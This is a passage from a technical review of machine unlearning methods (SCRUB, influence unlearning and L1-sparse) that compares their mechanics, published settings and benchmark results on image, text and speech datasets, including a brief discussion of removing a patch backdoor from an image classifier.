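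### Why few weights become exactly zero

In theory, an L1 penalty makes some weights exactly zero. At the minimum of the objective, a weight is zero if the gradient of the retain loss at that point is smaller in magnitude than γ. But ordinary gradient descent rarely brings a weight to exactly zero. With steps of 0.000005, a weight at 0.000003 moves to −0.000002 and back, repeatedly.

Noise from the batches disturbs the weight further. A loss gradient of 0.001 on one batch moves it by 0.00001, twice as far as the penalty does. The decaying schedule also weakens the penalty towards the end, so weights that came close to zero can grow again.

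A different update, soft thresholding, would produce exact zeros. After each step on the loss alone, it subtracts the learning rate times γ from every weight's absolute value, and sets the weight to zero if the result would be negative. Jia and colleagues do not use this or any other cut-off, and in one experiment they plot the L1 model at 0% sparsity. An owner who also wants a smaller network has to prune afterwards and measure the accuracy again.

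### What the L1 method takes for granted

As with fine-tuning, the owner needs the labelled retain set. The method does not use the forget set, so the owner can still run it after deleting those records. SCRUB and influence unlearning, as described above, cannot run without them.

The drawback is that the objective doesn't identify what to forget. The deletion request only removes examples from the batches. If the owner removes one image out of 50,000, the run is almost the same whichever image it was. The method also can't apply a stronger correction to an example that the model has memorized unusually well.

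The method works only if the unwanted knowledge sits in weights that training on the retained data does not preserve. A backdoor is a favourable case. An attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a chosen wrong label, so the trained model predicts that label whenever the patch appears. Clean images don't contain the patch, so training on them gives the model no reason to keep responding to it. Jia and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data, and the attack then succeeded on every test image with the patch. They report that L1-sparse unlearning effectively removed the backdoor and largely preserved normal accuracy.

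The L1 penalty works less well when the images to forget are chosen at random, because thousands of retained images from the same classes use many of the same weights. If the model memorised a forgotten photograph through small adjustments to those weights, training on the retained data will preserve most of them. Even a weight that the retained data doesn't need can remain if it is large enough, since the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each weight rather than a fixed share of it.

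Finally, the network must keep the abilities its owner wants after losing some of its weights. Jia and colleagues tested this indirectly by removing 100 to 300 classes from an ImageNet model and reusing its features for other tasks. With 100 classes removed, accuracy on a dataset of pet photographs was 85.83% after L1-sparse unlearning and 85.79% with a method that retrains the model, and unlearning took about half the time. The features evidently remained useful, but the model with no classes removed had already reached 85.70%, so the experiment provides little evidence of how thoroughly the method removed the unwanted classes.

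## How to set up a fair comparison of the three

Two papers can use the same baseline name for different procedures. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) ran L1-sparse as penalised fine-tuning on a dense network. They left pruning out for every baseline because they regarded it as a separate step that could precede any unlearning method. Their version of L1-sparse matches Jia and colleagues' definition, but some papers use the name for a version that prunes first.

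A fair comparison needs the right settings as well as the right procedure. Zhang and colleagues don't state the strength or schedule of the L1 penalty, and in Jia and colleagues' experiment a poor schedule alone more than doubled the average gap.

### Four versions of the influence step

Influence unlearning varies more. Zhang and colleagues build their own method on an influence-style step, and Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, run influence unlearning as one of four methods. Neither uses WoodFisher. Both use LiSSA, a recursion that estimates the inverse Hessian times a vector v without storing a matrix. It starts with P₀ = v and repeats

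P_j = v + (I − H_j/c) P_{j−1},

where H_j is the Hessian at a randomly drawn example, usually with damping, and c is a constant at least as large as the largest curvature. After enough rounds, P/c approaches the answer. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 the curvature is 1 everywhere, so for c = 2 and no damping P goes from v to 1.5v, then 1.75v, and approaches 2v. Dividing by 2 gives v, which is correct. LiSSA uses real second derivatives and so avoids the scale error of the empirical Fisher, but it falls short if it stops early. After one round it would give only 0.75v.

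The rest of the update also differs. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) includes certified removal, a closely related method that applies the step to the last layer only. Removing the 10 should change the value from 4 to 2. The table shows the result each published formula gives with an exact inverse and no damping or noise.

| Version | Curvature estimate | Weights changed | Result |
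|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | WoodFisher | All | 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LiSSA | All, then random noise | 2 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Hessian | Last layer | 3.8 |
| Jasiorski and colleagues | LiSSA | All | 10 |

Hsu and colleagues multiply the step by 0.1, which explains the 3.8. The formula Jasiorski and colleagues print has the opposite sign and doesn't divide by the number of examples, so it moves the value exactly onto the number it should forget. Their code may be correct, but a reader who implemented the method from the paper would strengthen the memory. They warn that results depend heavily on implementation and parameters.

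Damping can also make the update very small, even when the formula is correct. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues remove 1,000 of 50,000 images and use damping of 200. Their formula multiplies the forget set's average gradient by 1,000/49,000 and by the damped inverse. Wherever the curvature is far below 200, the update is one step of gradient ascent on the forget set with a learning rate of about 0.0001.

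### Published settings for SCRUB

SCRUB's objective is more uniform across papers, but its settings vary. α and γ weight the KL and cross-entropy terms on the retain set.

| Paper and task | α | γ | Optimiser and learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, small CIFAR-5 | 0.001 | 1 | SGD, 0.0005 |
| Hsu and colleagues, half a class of CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.6 | SGD, 0.0005 |
| Hsu and colleagues, a whole class of CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 75 | SGD, 0.0005 |
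| *RULER*, all ten main datasets | 0.6 | not given | Adam, 0.0005 |

In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), putting a weight on a loss term has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate for that term by the weight. With α at 0.001, the teacher therefore has almost no influence on retained images, and SCRUB becomes ordinary fine-tuning that alternates with gradient ascent on the forget set. With γ at 75, the cross-entropy has an effective learning rate of 0.0375, nearly four times the rate of 0.01 at which Hsu and colleagues trained the original model.

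*RULER* also uses a temperature of 2, which halves the logits before the softmax converts them to probabilities. A teacher output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) becomes about (0.68, 0.16, 0.16), so the student has a softer target than in the objective described earlier. Zhang and colleagues took their settings from SCRUB's released code, using the small-scale ones for a simple three-layer network and the large-scale ones for All-CNN and ResNet-18.

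### What a badly tuned baseline looks like

Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how a table can include such a baseline. They report F1 scores, which equal accuracy here because each image has one label. The last column averages the three absolute differences from the retrained model.

| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test set | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 82.67% | 90.10% | 82.39% | 0 |
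| Original | 87.97% | 90.71% | 83.04% | 2.19 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.84% | 92.25% | 84.31% | 3.75 |
| L1-sparse | 87.17% | 92.26% | 83.99% | 2.75 |
| NegGrad+ | 80.70% | 96.58% | 86.05% | 4.04 |
| SCRUB | 90.73% | 96.83% | 86.31% | 6.24 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 87.83% | 90.68% | 83.04% | 2.13 |

SCRUB left the model more accurate on the forget set than it was before unlearning. The original model still misclassified over 9% of its retained images, so SCRUB's descent epochs trained it further, and the ascent on the forget set was too weak to offset the resulting gain in accuracy. SCRUB's default settings were meant for models that already fitted their retained data.

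Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method performs best, but its scores on this dataset are within 0.14 points of the original model's, as the tiny step above would predict. The unchanged original model has a gap of 2.19, smaller than that of any other method in the table. A comparison should therefore always include the original model, and these scores are weak evidence for a method that barely beats it.

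Their Fisher forgetting baseline had exactly the same three averages as the original model, which suggests that its noise was too small to have any effect. Similarly, when Hsu and colleagues removed half a class of CIFAR-10, their fine-tuning baseline had a forget error of 0.00%, the same as the original model's.

A baseline can also give nearly the same results as a simpler one. In *RULER*'s main experiments, which use tabular data rather than images, SCRUB and fine-tuning had the same average forget accuracy, 84.9%, when the forget set was 5% of the data. Their retain and test accuracies agreed to within 0.1 points. Either weak settings or the data could explain this. Retain accuracy was only about one point above test accuracy, so the models had memorised little that either method could remove.

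A large spread between seeds is another warning. When Hsu and colleagues used SCRUB with γ at 75 to remove a CIFAR-10 class, all three runs reached the required forget error of 100%. Retain accuracy averaged 93.15%, with a standard deviation of 9.26 points. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, one run must have ended at roughly 80% and the other two close to 100%. The high effective learning rate is a likely cause.

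On their small CIFAR-5, the same method reached a forget error of 7.33% for a whole class, far below the 100% target. The forget set had 200 images and the batch size was 128, so each ascent epoch had only two updates. Kurmanji and colleagues used batches of 32 on a dataset of similar size.

The choice of optimiser can reverse a ranking. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, compared SGD with ASAM, which computes each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. They scored each model by multiplying three factors, one each for retain, forget and test accuracy relative to the retrained model. With CIFAR-100 images that the model had barely memorised, the scores were:

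| Method | SGD | ASAM |
|---|---|---|
| L1-sparse | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| SCRUB | 12.7 | 97.6 |

L1-sparse clearly wins with SGD but clearly loses with ASAM, even though Tang and Khanna used the same settings and starting model for both optimisers. Reporting only the SGD results would have made SCRUB look like a failure on this forget set.

### The starting model and the forget set

All methods should start from the same saved weights. Otherwise, differences in the original training can be mistaken for differences in unlearning. The model should also have finished training, or methods that train on the retain set will get credit or blame for improving the model. Zhang and colleagues' average gap penalises SCRUB for a test accuracy nearly four points above the retrained model's.

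Tang and Khanna avoid this penalty by using signed differences, so a model that exceeds the retrained model's accuracy gets a higher score. But the same rule rewards excessive forgetting. A forget accuracy 20 points below the retrained model's multiplies the score by 1.2, which suits removing a bias but not protecting privacy.

Each method must also remove the same examples. The retrained model's forget error was 5.41% when Jia and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, 9.47% when Hsu and colleagues removed half of a class, and 17.33% when Zhang and colleagues removed 1,000 random images and used a different network. A forget error of 9% would be too high in the first experiment, about right in the second and far too low in the third. Even within a single paper, drawing a separate random set for each method adds noise. If the true error is 10%, chance shifts the result by about three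 points with 100 forgotten images and one point with 1,000.

*RULER* controls well for the choice of forgotten records. For a given dataset and forget-set size, all four main methods and all ten training seeds use the same records, and a separate check repeats the experiment with other draws.

### The search budget

Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Zhang and colleagues set their damping to 1, 200 or 2,000 depending on the network and tuned NegGrad+ by hand, but left SCRUB at its default settings. Hsu and colleagues, however, adjusted SCRUB's γ between tasks.

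Extra tuning trials can make a method look better even if they find no better setting. If chance shifts the average gap by 0.5 points from run to run, the best of twenty equally good settings will look about 0.9 points better than a typical one. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this advantage.

Giving each method the same number of trials is only roughly fair, because some methods have more settings to tune. SCRUB has around ten, while L1-sparse has four main ones: the penalty, its schedule, the learning rate and the number of epochs. A grid with three values for each setting would need 81 runs for L1-sparse and about 59,000 for SCRUB. Random search is more practical, and every method should get the same limit on computing time.

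### Choosing settings without the retrained model

Choosing the setting with the smallest average gap uses information that the owner wouldn't have. During gradient ascent, for example, the forget error starts near zero and rises, so at some point it passes the retrained model's 5.41%. A researcher who knows that number can stop there and report a perfect match. An owner with a real deletion request would have to retrain the model to learn the number, and could then just use the retrained model.

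Zhang and colleagues argue that methods without a formal guarantee can be tuned only by comparing them with retrained models or by attacking them. They present their own guarantee as a guide that takes less work, because the owner can calculate its ε and δ directly. But they report ε values between 100 and 5,000. Even at 100, the definition allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so the guarantee excludes almost nothing. They also chose several constants in the calculation by hand and acknowledge that this makes the result imprecise.

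There are other ways to choose, depending on the task:

- In class forgetting, the target error of 100% is known in advance. The owner can keep the setting that reaches it with the highest validation accuracy on the other classes.
- In random forgetting, the owner can keep the setting with the smallest difference between the errors on forgotten and validation images, since a retrained model would do about equally well on both.
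- In selective forgetting, the same rule works with validation images from the affected class.

The last two rules also need a minimum validation accuracy, because otherwise a ruined model that misclassifies 90% of both sets would pass. When test images are used in place of validation images, the rule for random forgetting selects the decaying schedule from Jia and colleagues' three L1 schedules. That schedule also has the smallest average gap, so in this case the rule leads to the same choice without the retrained model.

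A membership inference attack can also guide the choice, but researchers should then use a different attack for the final score. Alternatively, they can retrain once for a practice forget set, tune every method on it, freeze the settings and run the comparison on new forget sets. They then use the retrained models for the new sets only to score the results.

### Repeating the experiment

Three seeds are common but often too few. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, L1-sparse and their own method differ by 0.66 points on the forget set, with standard deviations of 2.80 and 3.62. The original model's score varies by 3.01 points, so much of this spread probably comes from the starting models. If both methods start from the same model for each seed, researchers can compare them seed by seed, which removes the variation they share.

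*RULER* similarly pairs its original and retrained models by giving them the same initial seed. It runs unlearning only once per original model in its main experiments, so its ten seeds cannot separate variation in unlearning from variation in training.

### Access and cost

The three methods also need different data and resources, which can rule one out before any scores matter.

| | SCRUB | Influence unlearning | L1-sparse |
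|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | Every descent epoch | One pass for the average gradient, plus curvature samples | Every epoch |
| Forget set | Images only | Images and labels | Not needed |
| Extra memory | A second model | Stored gradients for WoodFisher | None |
| Reported share of retraining time | 12–20% | About 8% | About 7% |

Zhang and colleagues reduce the amount of retained data that an influence step needs. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, so the average gradient on the retain set can be calculated from the one on the forget set. With 1,000 forgotten images out of 50,000, this takes 1,000 gradient calculations instead of 49,000. The curvature estimate still uses retained images, and the shortcut gives the wrong gradient if training stopped before reaching a minimum.

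Hsu and colleagues consider it a drawback that SCRUB needs a second model, the teacher. For ResNet-18, the teacher takes up about 45 megabytes, so this objection matters mainly for much larger networks. Where it is possible to store the teacher's outputs instead, they take up only about 2 megabytes for 50,000 images and ten classes.

The times in the table are not directly comparable. The figures for influence unlearning and L1-sparse come from Jia and colleagues, and SCRUB's comes from Kurmanji and colleagues, who used a different training set-up. A method looks faster when it is compared with a longer retraining run.

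Counting passes through the data gives a rough way to compare running times. Jia and colleagues' training settings specify 182 epochs. Kurmanji and colleagues' CIFAR-10 schedules for ResNet have three to five descent epochs, each about a third slower than an ordinary training epoch because the teacher also processes every image. By this estimate, SCRUB would take about 2% to 4% of the retraining time, which suggests that it isn't inherently slower than the other two methods. A harder forgetting task may need more epochs.

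These figures exclude tuning time. Each L1-sparse run takes 7% of retraining time and tests only one penalty strength, so trying fifteen strengths takes longer than retraining once. Influence unlearning takes 8% for one run, but tuning it doesn't require repeating the whole run. The owner can compute the direction once and try many step lengths, each of which needs only an evaluation. For SCRUB, saved checkpoints let the owner compare stopping points within a run, but changing a loss weight or batch size means starting again. A fair report of speed gives both the time for one run and the total time for the search. If the settings also work for later deletion requests, the owner can spread the search time over all of them.

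## How the results change with the dataset and the data to be forgotten

When Jia and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training data and retrained, the new model misclassified 5.41% of the forget set on CIFAR-10 and 24.76% on CIFAR-100. After influence unlearning, the dense network misclassified 2.03% and 1.53%. The method had nearly the same effect on both datasets, but its gap from the retrained model grew from about 3 points to about 23 because the retrained model's error was much higher on CIFAR-100.

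### How much there is to forget

The target is the retrained model's error on the forget set, which depends on how well that model generalises to examples it never trained on. A random forget set is a fair sample of the data, so the retrained model does about as well on it as on test images. Its test error was 5.58% on CIFAR-10 and 25.54% on CIFAR-100, both close to its forget error. CIFAR-100 is harder because it has ten times as many classes and only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

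Suppose an owner wants to remove 100 images that the original model classifies correctly. A model trained without them would still get about 95 right on CIFAR-10 and about 75 on CIFAR-100. Unlearning has to change only the other 5 or 25 answers, which depend on memory of the particular images. A method that does nothing would therefore have a gap in forget error of about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100.

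A small gap on an easy dataset is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. As with the L1 schedules, the test error minus the forget error is a better measure. It is close to zero when no memory of a random forget set remains. Jia and colleagues' scores give these differences, in percentage points, for 10% random forgetting with ResNet-18. SVHN contains photographed house-number digits.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
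|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0 | 3.0 | 24.1 |
| Influence unlearning | 6.6 | 4.9 | 26.7 |
| L1-sparse | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.7 |

On CIFAR-10, L1-sparse unlearning did better than plain fine-tuning because it did less damage to the model. On CIFAR-100, it also removed about two-thirds of the memory that fine-tuning left behind, but its test accuracy was 3.6 points lower than fine-tuning's. The possible improvement on CIFAR-10 is too small to show this effect.

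Influence unlearning did poorly on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it misclassified 2.03% of the forgotten images and 1.74% of the retained ones, so most of its error on the forgotten images reflects general damage to the model. On SVHN it misclassified slightly more of the retained images than of the forgotten ones.

### Forgetting a whole class

In class forgetting, the retrained model's forget error is 100% on every dataset, so the target no longer depends on how well the model generalises. The remaining differences come from the methods and how they interact with the data. The table gives the forget errors Jia and colleagues report, including some for networks they pruned to 95% sparsity (83% on ImageNet) before unlearning.

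| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, dense | 11.48% | 22.53% | 15.00% | 63.60% |
| Fine-tuning, pruned | 51.93% | 73.64% | 46.39% | 74.66% |
| Influence unlearning, dense | 95.11% | 87.82% | 84.12% | 43.35% |
| Influence unlearning, pruned | 100.00% | 99.47% | 99.78% | not reported |
| L1-sparse | 100.00% | 100.00% | 93.11% | 99.85% |

L1-sparse unlearning comes close to the retrained model on every dataset. Its test accuracy was 0.17 points higher on SVHN and between 1.4 and 3.1 points lower on the other datasets. On ImageNet it also lost 3.7 points of accuracy on the retained images.

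Influence unlearning works much better for forgetting one class than for random forgetting, except on ImageNet. One class is a tenth of CIFAR-10, a hundredth of CIFAR-100 and about a thousandth of ImageNet. The forget set's share of the data shrinks as the task gets harder, so these results don't separate the effect of that share from the effect of task difficulty.

Fine-tuning is the least predictable of the methods. On pruned networks trained on SVHN, its forget error had a standard deviation of 19.6 points across trials. A comparison that removes only one class could easily be misleading about fine-tuning.

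### Where pruning first helps little

In class forgetting, pruning cut influence unlearning's average gap from 5.4 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.9 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100. The benefits were smaller in random forgetting. The CIFAR-10 averages below are Jia and colleagues' own, and the others are calculated from their scores with the same formula.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
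| Fine-tuning, dense | 2.7 | 3.2 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning, 95% sparse | 1.9 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| Influence unlearning, dense | 4.1 | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Influence unlearning, 95% sparse | 3.1 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| L1-sparse | 1.6 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

On CIFAR-100, pruning reduced influence unlearning's gap in forget error only from 23.23 to 21.63 points. It reduced the gap in membership score more, from 43.22 to 33.40 points, but half of that reduction came from using the sparse retrained model as the reference, which scored 44.87%, instead of the dense one, which scored 49.80%. Measured against the dense retrained model, the average gap after pruning would be 16.4 points, barely better than the 17.5 without pruning.

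Gradient ascent on CIFAR-100 left the forget error at 0.04% and the retain accuracy at 99.97%, both close to those of an unchanged model, so it had hardly altered the network. Its average gap was 17.8.

The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks, because pruning brought influence unlearning's forget error close to the sparse retrained model's mostly by making the model less accurate. The forget error rose from 2.03% to 6.51%, within 0.26 points of the retrained model's, but retain accuracy fell from 98.26% to 94.94%, and the test error was still 4.8 points above the forget error.

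### SCRUB on objects and faces

Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from CIFAR-10 and from Lacuna-10, the dataset of ten celebrities' faces. With ResNet, SCRUB's forget error was 70.33% on the first and 4.67% on the second. (These runs are separate from the ones in the rewinding comparison, which gave slightly different figures.)

| Model | CIFAR-10 forget error | CIFAR-10 test error | Lacuna-10 forget error | Lacuna-10 test error |
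|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 29.67% | 17.40% | 1.00% | 2.70% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00% | 17.37% | 0.00% | 2.63% |
| NegGrad+ | 53.7% | 22.7% | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| SCRUB | 70.33% | 18.04% | 4.67% | 3.00% |

For privacy, SCRUB seems to have worked better on faces than on objects, though the results could be read the other way. Its forget error was about 41 points higher than the retrained model's on CIFAR-10, but less than 4 points higher on Lacuna-10. The Lacuna-10 gap amounts to about four photographs, with a standard deviation of three between runs. The retrained model recognised 99 of the 100 deleted photographs because it had trained on hundreds of others of the same person.

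When the goal is to remove a bias, the highest forget error is best. SCRUB did well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on Lacuna-10, where it still gave about 95 of the 100 photographs their original label. NegGrad+ gave fewer of them their original label but raised the test error by 2 points.

The schedule may be part of the reason, along with the faces themselves. In Kurmanji and colleagues' settings, SCRUB makes 35 ascent updates on CIFAR-10 but only 16 on Lacuna-10. SCRUB can produce a high forget error on faces, since it reached 24.8% on Lacuna-5, the small version with five celebrities, against 4.8% for retraining. Separating the effect of the data from that of the schedule would require running SCRUB on both datasets with several strengths of ascent.

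In class forgetting, SCRUB was much more consistent. It reached 100% forget error on both CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, with test errors about one point above the retrained model's. It also reached 100% forget error on a class of CIFAR-100 with a larger network.

### Deep Unlearn: tuned methods on five datasets

All the results so far come from papers that introduced one of the methods. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) independently compares 18 methods. The researchers removed 10% of the training data from models for five image datasets, using ResNet-18 on all five and a small vision transformer on four. For each of the nine combinations, they started from ten separately trained models. They ran three searches of 100 trials each to find good settings for every method.

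To compute retention deviation, their main accuracy measure, they divide the unlearned model's accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets by the retrained model's, then add up how far the three ratios are from 1. For example, the original model for CIFAR-100 had ratios of 0.98, 1.81 and 1.02, so its deviation was 0.02 + 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.85. The forget ratio is high because the original model's forget accuracy was 98%, compared with about 55% after retraining.

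The table gives the deviations for ResNet-18. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and UTKFace contains more than 20,000 photographs of faces. "Failed" means the method did not produce ten usable models.

| Dataset | Original model | Fine-tuning | SCRUB | Influence unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.00 | failed | failed |
| FashionMNIST | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
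| UTKFace | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.15 | failed |

The first column again shows the effect of generalisation. On MNIST, the original model is already almost indistinguishable from the retrained one by this measure, so a good score there is little evidence that a method forgets well. On CIFAR-100, the original model deviates a lot from the retrained one, and SCRUB removed most of that deviation. On UTKFace, SCRUB removed little of the deviation because it reduced retain accuracy to 80%, even though it brought forget accuracy close to the target.

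Influence unlearning failed to run in six of nine settings, including all four datasets with the transformer. On the three datasets where it ran successfully, it did no better than the original model. Cadet and colleagues used the WoodFisher version from Jia and colleagues and tuned it as much as every other method, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain these results. They do not say why the runs failed.

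Cadet and colleagues ranked 18 methods by sorting them into three groups for each combination of dataset and network and counting how often each method was in the best group. Fine-tuning and a competition entry called Masked Small Gradients tied for first on retention deviation, each in the best group eight times out of nine. SCRUB was in the best group four times, and ten methods ranked above it. In a second ranking, based on a membership inference attack, eleven methods ranked above SCRUB. L1-sparse unlearning was not among the 18 methods.

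Fine-tuning's success is surprising because it misclassified only 0.78% of the CIFAR-100 forget set in Jia and colleagues' experiments. In *Deep Unlearn*, it misclassified about 45%, the same as the retrained model. The search for settings probably explains much of the difference, because it favored settings that matched the retrained model's accuracy. The retrained models also differed between the two studies. Both were ResNet-18s, but Jia and colleagues' misclassified only 24.76% of the CIFAR-100 forget set, so using the same dataset and architecture does not guarantee the same target.

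The ranking applies only to random forgetting, where the ideal method changes the model moderately. SCRUB's ascent is designed to push the forget error as high as possible, which is useful for other tasks, so a low rank here doesn't contradict its strong results in class forgetting.

### MUBox: published settings on different forget sets

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) implemented 23 methods and ran each with the settings from its original paper rather than retuning it. Its published tables cover CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and vary the forget set instead of the dataset.

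Their second-order method is in the same family as influence unlearning but is not the WoodFisher version. The table lists forget errors, converted from their forget accuracies.

| Forget set | Retrained | SCRUB | L1-sparse | Second-order update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images of one class | 6.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 images from all classes | 9.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One whole class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
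| 1,000 images with the lowest loss | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 images with the highest loss | 32.7% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

SCRUB removed a whole class perfectly but had almost no effect on any other forget set. In Kurmanji and colleagues' selective test, by contrast, it reached 70% forget error. When tuned in *Deep Unlearn*, it misclassified about 15% of the CIFAR-10 forget set, compared with about 13% for the retrained model. Published settings evidently do not transfer well even within CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that Kurmanji and colleagues chose their settings for forgetting 100 images, while Li and colleagues removed 1,000 and started from a more accurate model.

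The L1-sparse result is harder to explain. Jia and colleagues report a forget error of 100% for class forgetting on this dataset and architecture, while Li and colleagues found 3%. Both runs took a similar share of the retraining time, 6% for Li and colleagues and 7% for Jia and colleagues. Li and colleagues do not report the penalty's strength, its schedule or the momentum. Momentum alone can change the total shrinkage about tenfold, so a reimplementation could use the published penalty strength and still shrink the weights much less. Li and colleagues removed only class 0, so the choice of class might also matter, but this is less likely because Jia and colleagues' result had a standard deviation of zero across ten trials.

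SCRUB and L1-sparse both left the forget error at zero, whether the forgotten images came from all classes or were some of the images of one class. Their gap to the retrained model is larger for images from all classes only because the retrained model makes more errors on that set. For these two methods, Li and colleagues' results therefore do not support their conclusion that forgetting images from all classes is significantly harder.

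They also varied the size of the forget set from 2% to 20%, taking the images from one class in some tests and from all classes in others. Most methods kept a steady test accuracy throughout, though a method that hardly changes the model would be expected to do so.

### MU-Bench: beyond images, without a retrained model

Cheng and Amiri (2024), in *MU-Bench*, cover a wider range of data, including text, speech and video. They delete between 1% and 10% of the training examples at random and repeat each experiment with five seeds. Their main comparison includes SCRUB but not influence unlearning or L1-sparse. They describe SCRUB's results on five tasks as follows:

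| Dataset | Task | SCRUB's result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | Very similar accuracy on deleted, retained and test images |
| IMDB | Judging the sentiment of film reviews | Kept test accuracy but did not forget |
| DDI-2013 | Finding relations in biomedical text | Forgot, with slightly more loss of test accuracy than other methods |
| NLVR2 | Reasoning about pairs of pictures | Did not forget |
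| Speech Commands | Recognising spoken keywords | Lost too much test accuracy |

Cheng and Amiri use "forgot" in an unusual sense. They want accuracy on the deleted examples to be as low as possible, and they describe accuracy near random guessing as success. They reject the retrained model as a reference, partly because it often still performs well on the deleted data and so, in their view, cannot guarantee privacy.

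That argument is weak for a random forget set. A sentiment classifier that correctly labels nine out of ten new reviews should do the same for deleted ones, and accuracy near 50% on those reviews would reveal that they had been deleted. Much of SCRUB's apparent failure on IMDB may therefore be correct behaviour, but there is no way to tell how much without a retrained model.

The CIFAR-100 result is the reverse. Privacy requires equal accuracy on deleted and test images, but a retrained model would do much better on the retained images. The similar scores across all three sets suggest that SCRUB removed the model's memory of its training data in general.

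This dispute does not affect the Speech Commands result, because a large loss of test accuracy is a fault under either standard. None of the five methods forgot the deleted recordings without seriously damaging the model. Cheng and Amiri suggest that correlations between audio recordings may be responsible. This would fit SCRUB's requirement that the model be able to separate the forget set from the retained data, but they did not test the explanation directly.

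### Strongly memorised examples

A model has strongly memorised an example if it gets the example right only because it trained on it, so a model retrained without that example gets it wrong. A random sample of an easy dataset contains few such examples, but an experimenter can choose a forget set that contains more.

Li and colleagues measured memorisation indirectly, by ranking training images by their loss under the original model. Images with a high loss are likely to be unusual and hard to learn. The retrained model misclassified 32.7% of the 1,000 images with the highest loss and 6.9% of the 1,000 with the lowest. Loss is only a rough guide to memorisation, though, because the original model classified every image in both sets correctly.

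They call the high-loss set the "best case" for unlearning and the low-loss set the "worst case", because forget accuracy is generally lower on the high-loss set. The names should be swapped if methods are judged by their gap from the retrained model. SCRUB's gap was 31.9 points on the high-loss images and 6.9 on the low-loss ones, and L1-sparse's gaps were 30.2 and 6.9. The retrained model gets most of the low-loss images right, so a method can come close to it without forgetting much about them.

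The larger gap is avoidable. SalUn, which trains selected weights on random labels for the forget set, came within 8.6 points of the retrained model on the high-loss images and lost less than a point of test accuracy. A report on random forgetting should include results for at least one forget set with many memorised examples, because an average over a random sample can hide a complete failure on such examples.

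### Mislabelled examples

When the forget set consists of mislabelled data, a model retrained without it predicts different labels for most of those examples. The privacy and bias-removal goals then almost coincide, which suits SCRUB.

Kurmanji and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-5, which has 100 training images per class. They relabelled 50 images of class 0 as class 1 and 50 images of class 1 as class 0. The forget set consisted of these 100 images. They then tested the models on 200 correctly labelled images of the two classes. The table gives the share each model misclassified and the number it assigned to the other class of the pair.

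| Model | ResNet error | ResNet swaps | All-CNN error | All-CNN swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.0% | 92.0 | 49.0% | 80.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.0% | 79.3 | 43.7% | 67.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 47.5% | 69.0 | 42.3% | 62.0 |
| SCRUB | 19.0% | 19.7 | 26.0% | 18.0 |
| Retrained | 24.0% | 18.3 | 19.0% | 11.3 |

SCRUB removed most of the confusion with both networks, while fine-tuning removed little. The ResNet model already fitted all its correctly labelled training images, so fine-tuning on them changed it little, whereas SCRUB trains the model directly against the wrong answers.

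With ResNet, SCRUB's error was lower than the retrained model's only because it assigned fewer images to the other three classes. The retrained model's error of 24.0% corresponds to 48 images. It confused the two classes with each other in about 18 of these and assigned about 30 to the other three classes. SCRUB misclassified 38 images, about 20 by confusing the two classes and about 18 by assigning them to the other three.

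One possible explanation is that the mislabelled images still helped the original model. An image of class 0 labelled as class 1 blurs the difference between those two classes, but it can help to distinguish both from the other three. SCRUB may have kept some of this benefit, which the retrained model never had. If so, the lower error would be a sign that some influence of the forget set remained.

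On All-CNN, by contrast, the retrained model was better on both measures. With only three seeds per network, the fairest conclusion is that SCRUB roughly matched retraining.

Li and colleagues ran a larger test by swapping labels between five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. SCRUB was among the most effective methods with 2,500 mislabelled images and remained effective with 5,000. L1-sparse was less consistent. With 2,500 images it restored the test accuracy, but the model still gave many of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. With 5,000, Li and colleagues considered it the best compromise between accuracy and forgetting. They do not explain the improvement, and a single run at each size would not rule out chance.

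### Backdoored examples

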